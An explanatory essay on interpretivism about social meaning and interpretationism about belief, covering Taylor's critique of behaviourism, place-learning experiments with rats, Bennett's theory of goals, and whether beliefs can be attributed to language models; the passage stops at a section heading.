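# Interpretivism about social meaning and the attribution of beliefs and intentions to machines

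## What are the two kinds of interpretivism?

Two views in philosophy are called interpretivism. In the philosophy of social science, it is the view that nobody can understand social life without understanding what it means to the people who take part in it. In the philosophy of mind, it is the view that a being has beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them makes good sense of its behaviour. The two views developed separately, and writers on one often use the word without mentioning the other.

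Both kinds of interpretivism can start from an ordinary act. A woman at a meeting raises her arm to vote for a motion. "Her arm went up" and "she voted" are both true of this movement, but the second description implies more about her. It implies that she was aware of what was going on, raised her arm on purpose, and knew what a raised arm counts for at that point in a meeting. Charles Taylor, in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), lists doubts that might arise about such things and remarks that asking the voter whether she meant to vote for the motion will usually settle them. Whether the movement is a vote also depends on the people around her. The same movement is a bid in an auction room and a request to speak in a classroom. It could not be a vote among people who never decided anything by counting individual choices, whatever the woman had in mind.

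### Studying society through its meanings

Interpretivists about society start from the people around the voter. As Taylor notes, the idea that the human sciences need interpretation goes back to Wilhelm Dilthey, a nineteenth-century German philosopher who held that we explain nature but understand human life. The sociologist Max Weber built a method on *Verstehen*, the German word for understanding, in which a sociologist must grasp the meaning people attach to their own actions before explaining why those actions took the course they did. Peter Winch, a British philosopher, argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that actions have meaning because they follow rules that a community shares, so a student of a society must learn its rules much as a newcomer would. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, writing in the 1970s, used as his standard example an eyelid that closes and opens.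 The movement may be a twitch, a wink, or one boy's parody of another boy's wink, and a film of the eyelid would not show which.

Weber, Winch and Taylor disagree about where to find social meaning. Weber looks for it in what the individual agent has in mind, while Winch and Taylor place much of it in shared practices that exist before any particular person takes part in them. All three agree that even a complete record of people's movements leaves out something that a science of society has to describe.

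For Taylor, interpretation is the attempt to make sense of something unclear, either a text or something like one, such as a stretch of behaviour. He adds that the object must have a meaning for some subject, a condition that will matter for machines. Rock formations and snow crystals have patterns that an observer may find more or less coherent, but they don't meet this condition because there is nobody for whom the patterns mean anything.

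### Having a mind as being interpretable

The American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett asked what it takes for the voter herself to have the beliefs and desires that make her arm movement something she did for a reason. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, summarise the answer that they and others draw from Davidson and Dennett, which is that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

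The "if and only if" means that a system has beliefs when the hypothesis explains its behaviour well and has none when the hypothesis explains nothing. If the hypothesis does explain the behaviour well, no further fact could show that the system lacks beliefs. An observer at the meeting who hears the chair's question, sees the woman raise her arm, and follows what she says before and after may conclude that she wants the motion to pass and thinks her vote will help. If that is the best account of everything she does, then on this view it is true of her. Lederman and Mahowald stress that the theory requires little else. Each belief need not correspond to a particular state of the brain, and the system need not be conscious or intelligent.

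Philosophers state the condition in slightly different ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) uses a formula from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, which requires the hypothesis to include that the system is rational and to predict its actions sufficiently well. Because of the rationality requirement, a system fails the test if its actions fit no sensible combination of aims and opinions, even if an engineer could predict every action by other means.

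Interpretivists also disagree about whether being interpretable as having beliefs and desires is enough to have them. William Child distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which it is enough, from supplemented interpretationism, which also requires certain background conditions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this distinction to artificial systems. Some pure versions imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires. A philosopher who finds that absurd has a reason to add a condition, but must then explain why that condition and no other.

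The American philosopher David Lewis is usually grouped with Davidson and Dennett. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, for instance, discusses him between the two. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing else about him. He then set a task, which Chalmers (2025) quotes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." The rest is what Karl believes, desires and means. But Lewis fits the group imperfectly, because he wrote that he was asking only how the physical facts determine these other facts, not how anyone could find them out. For that reason Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, denies that Lewis is an interpretivist at all.

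### One word, several uses

The title of Byrne's paper shows why the name is confusing, since the paper is about Davidson and Dennett and has nothing to do with social science. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, also uses the name for a theory of belief. But Choi (2010), in *Political Theory After the Interpretive Turn*, uses "interpretivism" for Taylor's view of the human sciences, which is what a political scientist would expect it to mean. Philosophers of mind also disagree about the terms. Byrne records that Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used "interpretivism" for the looser claim that ascribing a belief involves some element of interpretation. Child called something close to Byrne's theory "interpretationism", but Dennett had used that word for a position he rejected, on which asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether she has style or talent.

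From here on, *interpretivism* means the view about society that runs from Dilthey to Taylor and Geertz, and *interpretationism* means the view that having beliefs and desires consists in being well explained by them. Neither implies the other. A sociologist may think that voting is unintelligible apart from its meaning for voters, and also that each voter's beliefs are structures in the brain, which an interpreter can get wrong. An interpretationist may ascribe beliefs to a solitary animal that takes part in no social practices.

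### Intentionality and propositional attitudes

Both traditions deal with states that are about something. Philosophers call this feature *intentionality*, which is broader than the everyday sense of "intentional". The fear of a dog, the memory of a street and the belief that it is raining all have intentionality, although none is an intention to do anything. An intention to vote has it too, because it is about voting.

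A *propositional attitude* is a state of this kind whose content a that-clause can express. Chalmers gives the example of the proposition that it is hot outside. Someone can believe it, want it to be true, or give it a probability of one half, and which attitude they have affects what they are likely to do. Hopes, fears, suppositions and intentions are also propositional attitudes. An attitude doesn't have to be active, since someone fast asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France.

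Chalmers insists on both the proposition and the attitude. Someone who knew only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* were active inside an AI system could not tell whether the system represented an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the full proposition would still not be enough. A system that represents that a war has broken out may believe this has happened or may have it as a goal, and anyone responsible for the system would want to know which.

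### Three kinds of behaviourism

Behaviourism, which dominated much of psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, tried to explain behaviour without appealing to such attitudes. Taylor began his career by criticising it, and interpretationists have often had to explain how their view differs from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes several doctrines that go by that name, and an argument against one may not apply to another.

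*Methodological behaviourism* is the rule that psychologists should study observable behaviour and leave out mental states. John Watson, its best-known advocate, wanted psychology to be a branch of natural science, and he thought a public science could not study private states. A psychologist who followed the rule at the meeting would record the chair's words and the rising arm.

*Logical behaviourism*, also called analytical behaviourism, is a thesis about what mental words mean. To say that the woman believes the motion is good is to say that she is disposed to behave in certain ways, such as raising her arm when the chair asks and arguing for the motion over lunch. Gilbert Ryle held a view of this kind, and Carl Hempel claimed in 1949 that every meaningful psychological statement translates into statements about physical behaviour. The translations proved hard to complete. Her belief disposes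 her to raise her arm only if she also *wants* good motions to pass, and "wants" is another mental word. Roderick Chisholm raised this difficulty in 1957, and it is one reason later philosophers ascribe beliefs and desires together.

*Radical behaviourism* is the doctrine of B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by the environment and the organism's history in it. If a hungry rat gets food after pressing a lever while a light is on, it becomes more likely to press the lever under that light. To explain why someone raises an arm at meetings, Skinner would likewise look for the past consequences of doing so. He accepted that things go on inside people, but objected that an inner cause such as "she saw it as a chance to vote" assumes the intelligent behaviour it was supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his doctrine as a combination of methodological behaviourism,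 logical behaviourism and this psychological programme, though some authors use "radical" for the programme alone.

Chalmers places Davidson and Dennett in a "broadly behaviourist" line because their interpreter works from behaviour and does not need to look inside the head. Byrne replies that interpretationism need not be behaviourist, since the interpreter may also know other facts, for example that the apparent person is a hollow shell under remote control from Mars. According to his formula, someone believes that *p* if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute to her the belief that *p*. This differs from the behaviourism of Ryle and Hempel because belief appears on both sides of the formula, and the interpreter has beliefs of her own. Hempel wanted to translate mental vocabulary away, whereas Byrne's formula keeps it and ties the truth about a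 mind to the judgement of someone who already uses that vocabulary well.

### Language models and the two questions

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn a piece of text into a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Developers train the network on large amounts of human writing, adjusting the numbers until it predicts well how the writing continues. They usually then train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant instead of just continuing whatever text it receives. As Lederman and Mahowald describe it, someone gives the model a prompt, and a program uses the probabilities to pick the next word partly by chance, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The text given to the model at each step is its *context*, which may include the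 developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. The same network can therefore answer the same question differently in two conversations, so Smolin and Wilder distinguish the base model from an *instance* of it, which is the base model together with a particular text in its context.

Interpretivism and its application to machines raise two questions. The first is whether meanings make social life what it is or merely accompany behaviour that a scientist could describe completely without them. The second is whether the success of an interpretation can justify the claim that a machine believes or intends something.

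Both views apply when a machine takes part in something like the meeting. In one experiment, Smolin and Wilder gave language models transcripts from the game of Werewolf, in which most of the players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf. They then asked whether the model would vote to eliminate a certain player if this were the last round. An interpretationist would ask whether a belief about that player's identity explains this answer and the model's answers to many related questions. An interpretivist would first ask whether the answer counts as a vote, since it is a string of text from a system that may have no stake in the game and for which perhaps nothing has any meaning. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether interpretationism is the right theory of belief and test only whether ascribing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict what it will do. Unless interpretationism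 or a similar theory is true, a good result on that test doesn't show that the model believes anything.

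## What did Charles Taylor think was wrong with behaviourism?

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), based on his Oxford doctoral thesis, Taylor first asked whether a science of behaviour could do without meanings. Much of the book concerns animals, especially the rats that American psychologists had been running through mazes for decades. The psychologists he criticised wanted laws connecting one physical event with another, and thought that talk of purpose could only hinder the search for them. Taylor argued that an explanation by purpose can be as testable as any other, and that behaviourists had ruled such explanations out before looking at the evidence.

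### Explaining behaviour by its goal

A dog sees a bone on the far side of a fence. If the gate is open, the dog runs through it, and if it is shut, the dog digs. Most people would say the dog is trying to get the bone in both cases. This explanation can look unscientific, because the dog doesn't have the bone until later, and nothing in the future can cause what happens now.

Taylor's definition of *teleological explanation*, which Ayers (1984) quotes in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, removes the difficulty. Let G be the goal, B the behaviour, and S the state of affairs just before the behaviour. An explanation is teleological if it explains B by the fact that S "required B for G to come about". In the example, S includes the positions of the dog, the bone and the shut gate. Given these positions, the dog must dig to reach the bone. This is true before the dog starts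 digging, so the cause comes before the behaviour, as usual.

The corresponding law is that whenever the situation requires behaviour B for goal G, the animal does B. Running round a fence and digging under it involve different movements, but the same law covers both, as well as any other behaviour a fence might require.

Often more than one action would achieve a goal. In Ayers's example, someone reaches into a basket for something to eat and takes the apple, though the orange or the banana would have served as well. Her goal explains why she took some fruit but not why she took the apple. If she had agreed to eat no more apples or oranges, her goal would be to get a banana, and that would explain why she took the banana. Taylor called the first kind of explanation weaker and the second stronger, and thought the stronger kind suits animals best.

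Taylor argued that such laws can be tested, because an observer can find out what a situation requires by examining it, without waiting to see what the animal does. If a dog that has gone after every other bone looks at this one and lies down, the law has failed. This was his answer to the suspicion that the laws are empty because an observer could always credit the dog with whatever goal it reached. He therefore counted teleological explanations as empirical, since observation can refute them, and as causal, since we use them to explain an event by what came before it. He did not count them as *mechanistic*, his word for causal explanations that make no mention of goals.

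But a law can hold and still depend on a more basic one. Taylor imagined a mechanical dog programmed to chase rabbits. A goal law fits its movements, yet an engineer can explain why the law fits by describing the machinery, without using the idea of a goal. For Taylor, animals and people act for purposes in the full sense only if the most basic explanation of their behaviour is teleological. Most of the later dispute was about this condition.

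### Why behaviourists ruled goals out

Behaviourists wanted to identify stimuli and responses independently of each other and of any goal. A stimulus might be a light of a certain brightness, and a response might be a turn to the right. A teleological law breaks this rule. For example, "The situation requires digging for the dog to get the bone" mentions both the goal and the behaviour that the law is supposed to explain.

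Taylor thought the rule combined a reasonable demand with an unreasonable one. The reasonable demand is that an observer be able to tell, before the dog digs, whether the situation requires digging, and a teleological law meets it. Behaviourists also required that the description of the cause not refer to the effect. Taylor called this requirement atomism and denied that testing depends on it. He took it to be an assumption that the world consists of separate events connected only by laws, and he thought animals might turn out not to fit that assumption.

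He also reconstructed how the behaviourists had arrived at the ban. They assumed that every cause is a separate event that produces its effect, so "the dog dug because of its purpose" had to name another such event. Since nobody observes this event, it had to be hidden and somehow interact with the causes that people do observe. No experiment could check that, so scientists had to ignore it. Taylor called this reasoning a "self-induced illusion of necessity". It works only if one has already treated the purpose as a hidden thing and assumed that the mental is unobservable. Taylor thought that we often observe another person's state of mind simply by observing the person.

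Removing the ban makes the choice between the two forms of explanation partly empirical, since researchers must find out which form accounts for what animals do. It does not show that any animal has purposes, and Taylor did not think the evidence available in 1964 was enough to decide. In *Behaviour and Action*, a review of the book, Sedgwick (1966) remarked that Taylor was content in the end to leave the question to experiment.

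### Place learning and response learning

Psychologists had already run experiments on a closely related question. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, traces them to a dispute between Clark Hull and Edward Tolman. Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943) gave the fullest version of the view that learning joins stimuli to responses. On this view, when a hungry rat responds to a stimulus and then gets food, its hunger falls and the connection strengthens, until the stimulus triggers the response automatically. Tolman, who also started from behaviourism, thought a rat learns the layout of its surroundings and comes to expect food at a certain place.

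In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish tested the two views against each other in a maze shaped like a plus sign. Rats started sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south, and chose between east and west at the crossing. In the place task the food stayed in one arm, say the west. In the response task the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. If that was a right turn, the food was in the west arm when the rat started from the north and in the east arm when it started from the south.

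On a stimulus–response account, the response task should be easier because the rat needs only one habit, turning right at the crossing, and every meal strengthens it. In the place task, the rat has to turn right when it starts from the north and left when it starts from the south. Until it tells the two approaches apart, a meal after a right turn strengthens a movement that will be wrong the next time the rat starts from the south.

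The goal law leads to the opposite prediction. In the place task, G (being at the west end) stays the same, so the rat can succeed from either side by taking whichever turn leads there. In the response task, the rewarded place depends on where the rat starts. A rat that returns to where it last ate will go wrong whenever the experimenters change its starting point.

The place learners did much better. Williams (1974) reports in *An Application of Geometric Principles to the Place-Versus-Response Issue* that all of them reached the learning criterion within eight trials, while only three of the response learners ever reached it. Whyte writes in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* that the criterion was ten errorless trials in a row, which are apparently not counted in the eight, and that the three successful response learners came from a group of eight that had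 72 trials. Tolman's team concluded that rats can learn either way but that heading for a place is the simpler and more primitive disposition.

The same team had run another experiment, described in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946). Over four days they taught rats to cross a round table, go through an alley, and follow a path that turned left, then right, then right again to a box of food. On the fifth day they blocked the alley and offered twelve long, straight paths fanning out from the table. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36 per cent) took the one that ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had chosen at random, only four or five would have done so. Only nine per cent took either of the two paths nearest the original route.

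A rat that had learned only a sequence of turns would have had no reason to prefer this path, which it had never run along. But a lamp had stood behind the food box throughout, and a critic could say that the rats simply ran towards the light. Tolman and colleagues replied that the light fell at nearly the same angle on the paths to either side, yet only five rats chose those paths.

They also used the experiment to define "this rat expects food at location L". Earlier statements of Tolman's theory had implied that the rat would run down the path on which it had been trained, and a follower of Hull could accept that by calling it a response tendency. Under the new definition, a hungry rat expects food at L if, when its usual path is blocked and others are open, it takes the path that points directly to L. This identifies the response by its relation to the place of the food, which the behaviourists'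 rule forbade.

Other laboratories failed to repeat the short-cut result. Williams describes two studies by Gentry, Brown and colleagues. One gave the rats more training, and the other made sure they had learned the route first. In these studies, 30 per cent and 52.5 per cent of the rats chose paths next to the blocked one. In 1948, Kendler and Gasser found that only 5.6 per cent took the shortest path in a maze with few landmarks around it.

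The result from the plus maze also depended on the setting. Blodgett and McCutchan trained rats to run from one starting point to one food arm, so a rat could succeed either by remembering the place or by repeating the turn. The room was uniform except for a reflecting disc beside the maze. When the experimenters moved the disc to the opposite side, most rats kept making the same turn. Goodman points out that the test is flawed because running towards a single disc could itself be a learned response to a stimulus.

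Frank Restle reviewed the controversy in 1957 and concluded that rats use whatever relevant cues are available, rather than being place learners or response learners by nature. They tend to learn places in a room full of distinctive objects and turns in bare surroundings. Goodman reviews later work in which rats trained on a task with two solutions usually head for the place at first and repeat the turn after long practice. Stress makes them more likely to repeat the turn.

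These results support Taylor against the view that all learning consists of fixed responses to fixed stimuli. They are much weaker evidence that the basic laws of rat behaviour are teleological. Restle explained place learning by the cues available to the animal, and the habits that Hull described do appear, sometimes in the same rats a few days later.

### Purpose under other names

Hull knew that animals take detours and switch routes, and he tried to explain this without appealing to purpose or expectation. He thought that attributing these to animals meant projecting human thoughts onto them. To guard against this, he advised psychologists to think of an animal as "a completely self-maintaining robot, constructed of materials as unlike ourselves as may be".

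Hull's theory nevertheless relied on more than visible stimuli and movements. Behaviourists of his generation allowed *intervening variables*, unobserved quantities that they tied to measurable conditions and responses. Ayers gives the example of a drive to eat, which a psychologist might define by the hours since the last meal and by how the animal responds to food. Hull also supposed that a rat on its way to food begins to make small parts of the eating response, such as chewing or salivating. These "fractional anticipatory goal responses" produce sensations that the rat can learn to respond to. If several routes have led to the same food, the shared anticipation joins them into what he called a habit-family hierarchy, so that when one route is blocked, the next strongest habit takes over.

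Taylor argued that terms like these brought purpose back in while seeming to leave it out. The routes in a habit family may have no movements in common, and they form a family because they lead to the same goal. Theorists usually inferred the anticipatory chewing from the fact that the rat was making for food, then used the chewing to explain why it was making for food. If a behaviourist tied the extra terms strictly to physical measurements, the theory would fail to predict new routes, but loosening them until the predictions came out right would make them pick out the same cases as "whatever the situation requires for G".

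The word "response" raised a similar problem. Ayers notes that in Skinner's experimental box, a response is a press of the bar, whichever movements the rat makes to press it. The psychologist counts different movements as the same response because they have the same effect. Taylor concluded that nobody can define "stimulus" and "response", as behaviourists use the words, by physics or physiology alone.

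Hull could reply that anticipatory responses explain how an animal comes to seek goals, rather than presupposing that it does, if they are real bodily events that researchers can measure separately. Sedgwick doubted that Taylor had ruled out replies of this sort, since behaviourists can easily add clauses to their theories to handle awkward cases. The charge also fits Skinner poorly, because he never claimed to identify responses by movement alone. He even called operant behaviour, the kind that depends on its past consequences, the field of purpose. *Explanation, teleology, and operant behaviorism* (1976) uses Taylor's own analysis of goals to give Skinner's claim limited support, and disputes Taylor's view that all behaviourist research programmes are mechanistic.

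### The situation as the agent sees it

Tolman's team had taken the food box away on the day of the short-cut test, so running down the direct path would not have got a rat any food. The situation therefore did not require the rat to run that way for the goal of getting food. The formula works only if it concerns how things seem to the animal, and Taylor revised it accordingly. In the version that Ayers quotes, an explanation of human behaviour is teleological only if "requiring B for G" means requiring it "in the view of the agent".

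Suppose the voter at the meeting mishears the chair's call for votes against the motion and raises her arm to support it. Keeping her arm down would have served her aim, but she raised it because she thought the chair was calling for votes in favour. A physicist could fully describe the chair's voice and the movement of the voter's arm without mentioning what she thought. For Taylor, explaining what people do means showing what the situation meant to them, which involves the concepts through which they understand it. His 1971 essay extended the point to meanings that belong to a whole society.

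It follows that how the agent understands an action determines which action it is. She understood herself to be supporting the motion, so anyone who calls her movement a vote against it has described its effect rather than what she was trying to do. Behaviourists had hoped to describe movements neutrally first and explain them afterwards. If Taylor is right, they cannot say which action they want to explain until they know something about the agent's purposes.

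He also held that calling a movement an action is a claim about why it happened. If the woman means to raise her arm but a spasm lifts it first, she has not voted. So if science could explain every human movement by laws that make no reference to goals, as it can with the mechanical dog, the ordinary concepts of action, in their present sense, would no longer apply to people.

### Could a complete mechanism leave purposes in place?

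Engineers had already built machines that worked entirely by physical causes yet seemed to pursue goals flexibly. Sedgwick complained that Taylor hardly dealt with the models of cybernetics, the study of such self-regulating systems. Sedgwick added that if Taylor's "intentionality" meant only being directed at a goal, an automatic washing machine has it. Taylor's condition about basic explanation does exclude the washing machine, because an engineer can explain everything it does without mentioning a goal. But physiologists might one day be able to explain everything people do in the same way.

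The physiologist Denis Noble pressed this point in the journal *Analysis* in 1967. In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* (Noble 2022), he recalls objecting that Taylor's defence of teleology seemed to need differences in behaviour with no corresponding difference in the nervous system, which he found hard to accept. If every difference in behaviour does have a corresponding difference in the nervous system, a physiologist could in principle match every goal law with a law that mentions no goals. For example, where the goal law explains a rat's left turn by the food being on that side, the physiologist would give the brain state that produces the turn.

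Taylor replied that his argument did not require a gap in the physical events. Suppose an observer lists a series of actions and the neural event that accompanies each one. The neural events may show no order that would explain the behaviour, even though the actions make obvious sense as steps towards a goal. Only the description of the actions would then explain the behaviour.

Noble found this reply very interesting, but answered that it made the question a conceptual one. If both sides accept all the correlations and disagree only about which list explains anything, he argued, no further experiment can settle the disagreement. He seems partly right. Physiologists can investigate whether the neural events behind one kind of action have something in common, so evidence still matters. For instance, researchers have traced place learning mainly to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain,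 and further work might uncover a neural pattern as orderly as the behaviour. But research cannot decide how much order a pattern needs before it counts as an explanation.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with Taylor's earlier claim that the mechanical dog has no real purposes simply because its machinery accounts for its movements. In the journal *Mind*, the philosopher D. H. Mellor argued in 1968 that Taylor's book contained two fallacies, and L. G. Holborow defended Taylor in 1970.

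Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher, drew a harsher conclusion in "The Conceivability of Mechanism" (1968). He imagined a complete theory of the nervous system that explains every movement of a man climbing a ladder to get his hat from the roof. If processes in the man's body fully explain the climbing, Malcolm argued, then his wish for his hat had nothing to do with it. Unlike Taylor, Malcolm did not think it was an empirical law that people do what they believe will get them what they want, unless something stops them. If a man can climb the ladder and nothing deters him, but he stays on the ground, we conclude that he did not really want the hat or did not think the ladder would help. Discoveries about the brain could therefore neither support the principle nor replace it. Malcolm also pointed out that asserting something is an intentional act. If mechanism rules out intentional acts,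 then nobody could assert that mechanism is true if it were true.

Taylor took up the same puzzle in "How is Mechanism Conceivable?" (1971). He thought that people feel driven to mechanism because the only alternative they can imagine is a soul that interferes with the brain. He proposed another alternative, that a science of the brain might turn out to need concepts of purpose to describe what the brain does. He also argued that an adequate deeper theory would have to preserve the distinctions people already draw, such as that between raising an arm and having it jerk upwards, and explain what they rest on. Malcolm treated the complete theory as a rival to the everyday explanation, whereas Taylor thought that a theory that left out the difference between acting and merely moving would have failed to explain something everybody knows.

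In *Mechanism and Rationality*, Williamson defends *explanatory incompatibilism*, a view close to Malcolm's, which holds that mechanistic and intentional explanations of the same behaviour exclude each other. Ayers argues that they are compatible because they answer different questions. Someone who asks why the man is on the ladder may want to know what he is after, or what history of rewards made him likely to climb, and the two answers need not compete. Malcolm would reply that they do compete, because both are meant to explain why the same body went up the ladder.

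### From goals to beliefs

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used Taylor's analysis in a way that does not depend on refuting mechanism. He built a theory of belief on it in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) and summarised the theory in *Cognitive ethology* (1983). The latter was a reply to Daniel Dennett's proposal that students of animal behaviour should treat animals as rational agents with beliefs and desires. Bennett thought the proposal needed an account of what an animal's behaviour must be like to justify treating the animal this way.

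He calls an animal *a*/G when, given its make-up and situation, doing *a* would soon bring it to the outcome G. For example, a hungry animal is climbing/eating if climbing would soon lead to its eating. The simplest goal law is that, for any action *a* the animal is physically able to do, it does *a* whenever it is *a*/G.

No real animal obeys such a law. Bennett could decide to feed an animal if and only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession, and the animal would go hungry unless he somehow informed it of the arrangement. So the law must be that the animal does *a* whenever it *registers* that it is *a*/G. Registration has the same role that "in the view of the agent" had for Taylor, but it is basic enough to apply to simple animals. Belief is one kind of registration and differs from other kinds only in degree.

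Bennett allowed that a goal law need not be the most basic one. Even if every movement has a mechanistic explanation, a goal law is justified when it unites events that no single mechanistic law covers. If one mechanistic law does cover them all, it is preferable because it is more basic and its concepts apply more widely. He suggested that two or three mechanistic laws might also be preferable to a single goal law. He stated this for any system, with animals as his example, so being a machine does not by itself rule out having goals.

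Taylor's example is an animal that escapes from leopards. Suppose it makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain smell, and that the smell usually means a leopard and the movement usually leads to safety. A chemist can define the smell and a physiologist can define the movement, so saying that the animal is avoiding leopards adds nothing to the explanation. To find out whether the animal does more than respond to the smell with this movement, observers must look at cases where something else reveals the leopard, or where the usual movement would not help. If the animal still does what will get it to safety, a law about avoiding leopards explains behaviour that a law linking the smell to the movement does not.

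By this standard the plus maze was a weak test of purpose, because two stimulus–response laws, one for each starting point, cover everything a trained place learner does. The short-cut maze was a stronger test, since it offered the rats paths they had never run, but later laboratories could not repeat the result.

Bennett required still stronger evidence for saying that one animal wants another to believe something. Suppose Tom, a monkey, gives an alarm call and Sam runs into the trees. Tom may want Sam to think there is a leopard nearby, or may simply want Sam in the trees. Observers would have reason to mention leopards in describing what Tom wants only if they saw him prompt Sam to do many different things on different occasions, with nothing in common except that each suits the presence of a leopard. Even then, Tom might only want Sam to do something appropriate to a leopard. Bennett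 thought it would be hard to find evidence that Tom wants Sam to believe something.

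## Are social meanings part of the practices they belong to?

The woman who votes at a meeting needs an institution to do so, whereas Bennett's monkeys could avoid leopards, and perhaps mislead one another, without any institutions. In 1964 Taylor had argued that an explanation of what she does must describe the situation as she sees it. In "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971), he added that many of the terms in which she sees it belong to the practices of her society, and that those practices would not exist without them. If he is right, a political scientist could record everything people do and everything they think about it, and still miss the meanings that are part of their practices.

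### Meaning for a subject

We ordinarily say that a demand, a gesture or a situation can mean something to someone. Taylor calls this *experiential meaning* and says it has three features. It is *for a subject*, who may be one person or a group. It is *of something*, such as an action, which an observer could also describe without mentioning its meaning. It exists only *in a field*, because each meaning depends on its contrast with others.

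His example is how a subordinate behaves towards a superior, who may find the behaviour respectful, cringing, mildly mocking or insolent. Each of these terms gets its meaning partly from the others, just as the shades that "red" covers depend partly on the neighbouring colour words. Once people learn to tell irony from plain respect, they mean something narrower by "respectful". The whole range also depends on rank, because nobody can be insolent to a superior where nobody gives orders.

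A person can be insolent only through some posture, remark or silence, but no particular one is required. A bow can be insolent, and so can a failure to bow, so a list of postures doesn't tell us what they mean. The meaning of words has a fourth element because words are about things in the world, whereas a cringing posture can have experiential meaning without referring to anything.

We tend to explain terms for such meanings by using other such terms. Someone who feels shame is in a situation she finds shameful or humiliating, and she wants to hide or to undo the disgrace. But Taylor points out that we can identify shameful situations only by the feeling they provoke. Her hiding also differs from hiding from an armed pursuer, because she wants to cover up her shame. An explanation of the feeling, the situation or the response therefore has to refer to the other two. A newcomer learns all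 three together by entering, at least in imagination, into the way people in that society blame and admire each other. This is a case of the hermeneutic circle, in which only other readings can support a reading.

Words also affect the feelings they describe. A good novel may make a reader aware of an emotion she had not noticed, and Taylor thinks nobody can draw a sharp line between her recognising more and her becoming able to feel more. He rejects the view that emotional vocabulary merely labels feelings that already exist. He also denies that people feel whatever they think they feel, because they can deceive themselves. Suppose a man has always described his hostility to a colleague as concern for standards, then realises it is envy. The new description corrects a mistake, but it also changes what he feels, because once he admits the envy he no longer feels it as righteous indignation.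 Taylor concludes that human beings are *self-interpreting animals*, whose feelings and actions consist partly in how they understand them. A social scientist who interprets those feelings and actions is therefore interpreting something that is already an interpretation.

### Acts on one side, opinions on the other

Taylor's main target in 1971 was the behavioural political science of the previous two decades. Its researchers wanted what he calls *brute data*, which nobody can challenge by offering another reading. Unlike the psychologists who tried to begin from bare movements, they accepted acts such as voting and signing a petition, because institutional rules tie these closely to a physical movement. They also accepted plainly physical acts, such as sending tanks into the streets.

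They then treated what an act meant to people as a separate set of facts about individuals. A voter may think she is saving her party's honour or defending free speech. Researchers would write statements expressing such attitudes, ask people whether they agreed, and look for correlations between the answers and the acts. Taylor cites a 1964 article by the political scientist Herbert McClosky for the finding that politically active people are more likely to agree with statements meant to express the values underlying the system.

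One could object that somebody had to interpret those values to write the questions. Taylor thought political scientists could reply that a correlation between answers and acts holds however the researchers thought of the questions. He objected instead to the division between acts in the public world and meanings in individual minds. Gabriel Almond and Bingham Powell, for example, defined political culture as a pattern of individual attitudes and orientations towards politics. According to Taylor, this division covers what happens and what everyone thinks of it, but leaves out the meaning that an act must have to be that act.

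### Negotiating and voting

When two companies negotiate over a price, either can make a new offer, bargain in bad faith or break off the talks. Taylor argues that these descriptions apply only to parties who understand themselves as separate and free to agree or refuse. A survey could record whether each negotiator trusts the other and approves of bargaining, which are personal opinions they bring to the negotiation. The idea that walking out counts as breaking off the talks is not a personal opinion of this kind, because there could be no negotiation unless their society already had that idea. Taylor calls such ideas *intersubjective meanings*, and says that they are "out there in the practices themselves" as well as in people's minds.

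He contrasts negotiation with decision-making in the traditional Japanese village, as the historian Thomas C. Smith described it in 1959. The villagers highly valued unanimity. They discussed matters and adjusted their differences, but they would have considered their consensus shattered if two parties had formed, each trying to outvote the other or extract the best terms. A visitor who reported that they were negotiating would have misdescribed what they were doing.

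Taylor thinks it would also be misleading to say only that the villagers lack our vocabulary for negotiation, as they might lack the vocabulary of Newtonian mechanics. People who have never heard of Newton live under the same heavens as those who have, and merely understand them differently. But the villagers have a different practice from ours, rather than the same bargaining under another name.

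Taylor admits that his village is simplified. Evidence of hard bargaining there would do little to weaken his argument, since he needs only the possibility of a society without the practice. His admission that the villagers adjust their differences is a bigger problem, because if both societies do so, a political scientist can compare how they do it. Almond and Powell made such comparisons using the general functions "interest articulation" and "interest aggregation". Taylor replied that these terms come from a bargaining culture, so they either misdescribe other societies or fit them so loosely that they explain little. This is a fair complaint about those two terms, but it does not show that every general term will fail. Taylor himself uses one when he describes the rise of Puritanism as a change in people's stance towards the sacred, a category that neither Puritans nor medieval Catholics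 had.

Taylor's clearest case is voting. People vote when they combine many individual choices into a single result by some rule of preponderance, such as a simple majority. He says that raising hands or counting slips of paper is not voting unless it has this significance. Voters must also be able to tell a valid vote from an invalid one, and therefore a real choice from a forced or faked one. He does not require them to decide completely independently, so a woman who votes as her family always has is still voting. But people to whom the distinction between choosing and being made to choose did not apply could not hold a vote in any sense we would recognise.

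### From the rules of chess to unwritten practices

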